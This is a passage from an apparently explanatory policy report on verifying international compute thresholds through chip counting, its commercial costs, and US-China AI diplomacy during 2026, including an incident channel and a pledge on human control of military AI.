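The commercial cost would far exceed the cost of inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. At that price, the world's stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be worth about $630 billion, although newer chips deliver the same performance for less money. Companies bought many of these chips to train larger models, and a low threshold would forbid that training.

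Strict controls could also backfire by giving outsiders a reason to build their own supply chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theory model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation, while lax ones let evasion continue. Chip tracking relies on there being few fabs, so every new one outside the regime weakens it.

In response to the concern about power, Scher and colleagues argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people at a private company could end up controlling a superintelligent AI, which they think would concentrate power far more than a council of states would. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow powers, openness and control by several governments. They concede that industry and financial markets would bear costs, but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify them.

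These answers will persuade people who think superintelligence is near and dangerous. A government that expects AI to remain an ordinary, profitable technology would see large costs and little benefit. Countries without a seat on the Executive Council could object even if they shared the fear, because the council may invite them to its debates but need not give them a vote. Letting importing countries vote on production caps would be a modest way to meet this objection.

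Supporters have a better answer on rival supply chains, because it does not depend on forecasts about AI. Export controls already give China a strong reason to build its own chip supply chain. An agreement that included China would open its fabs to inspection and let its companies buy from TSMC. China would probably keep building fabs in case the United States withdrew, but inspectors could at least count the chips those fabs made.

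### Diplomacy in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI but have announced no plan to count chips. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. That may help talks start, but an agreement on a compute threshold would have to cover chips.

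On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Those tools would have to include verification, since rival governments are unlikely to slow their own companies on each other's word.

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues expected little agreement (*AI Safety*, 2026). The summit produced a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). But a compute threshold with inspections would require the United States to limit its AI development and open it to inspectors. Trump told reporters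 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and said of its lead over China, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Neither side has explained how it would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

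A chip register could not verify this pledge, because it concerns what happens inside a command centre. A compute threshold would be easier to check, because inspectors can count hardware, but it would require far more from both governments.

Scher and colleagues suggest working up to a full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The incident channel could be a first step. The two governments could then hold a joint trial at one server factory in each country, using older chips that neither considers secret. Neither would have to accept a threshold first, and both would learn how often seals break by accident, how many counts fail for harmless reasons and how much the inspections cost.
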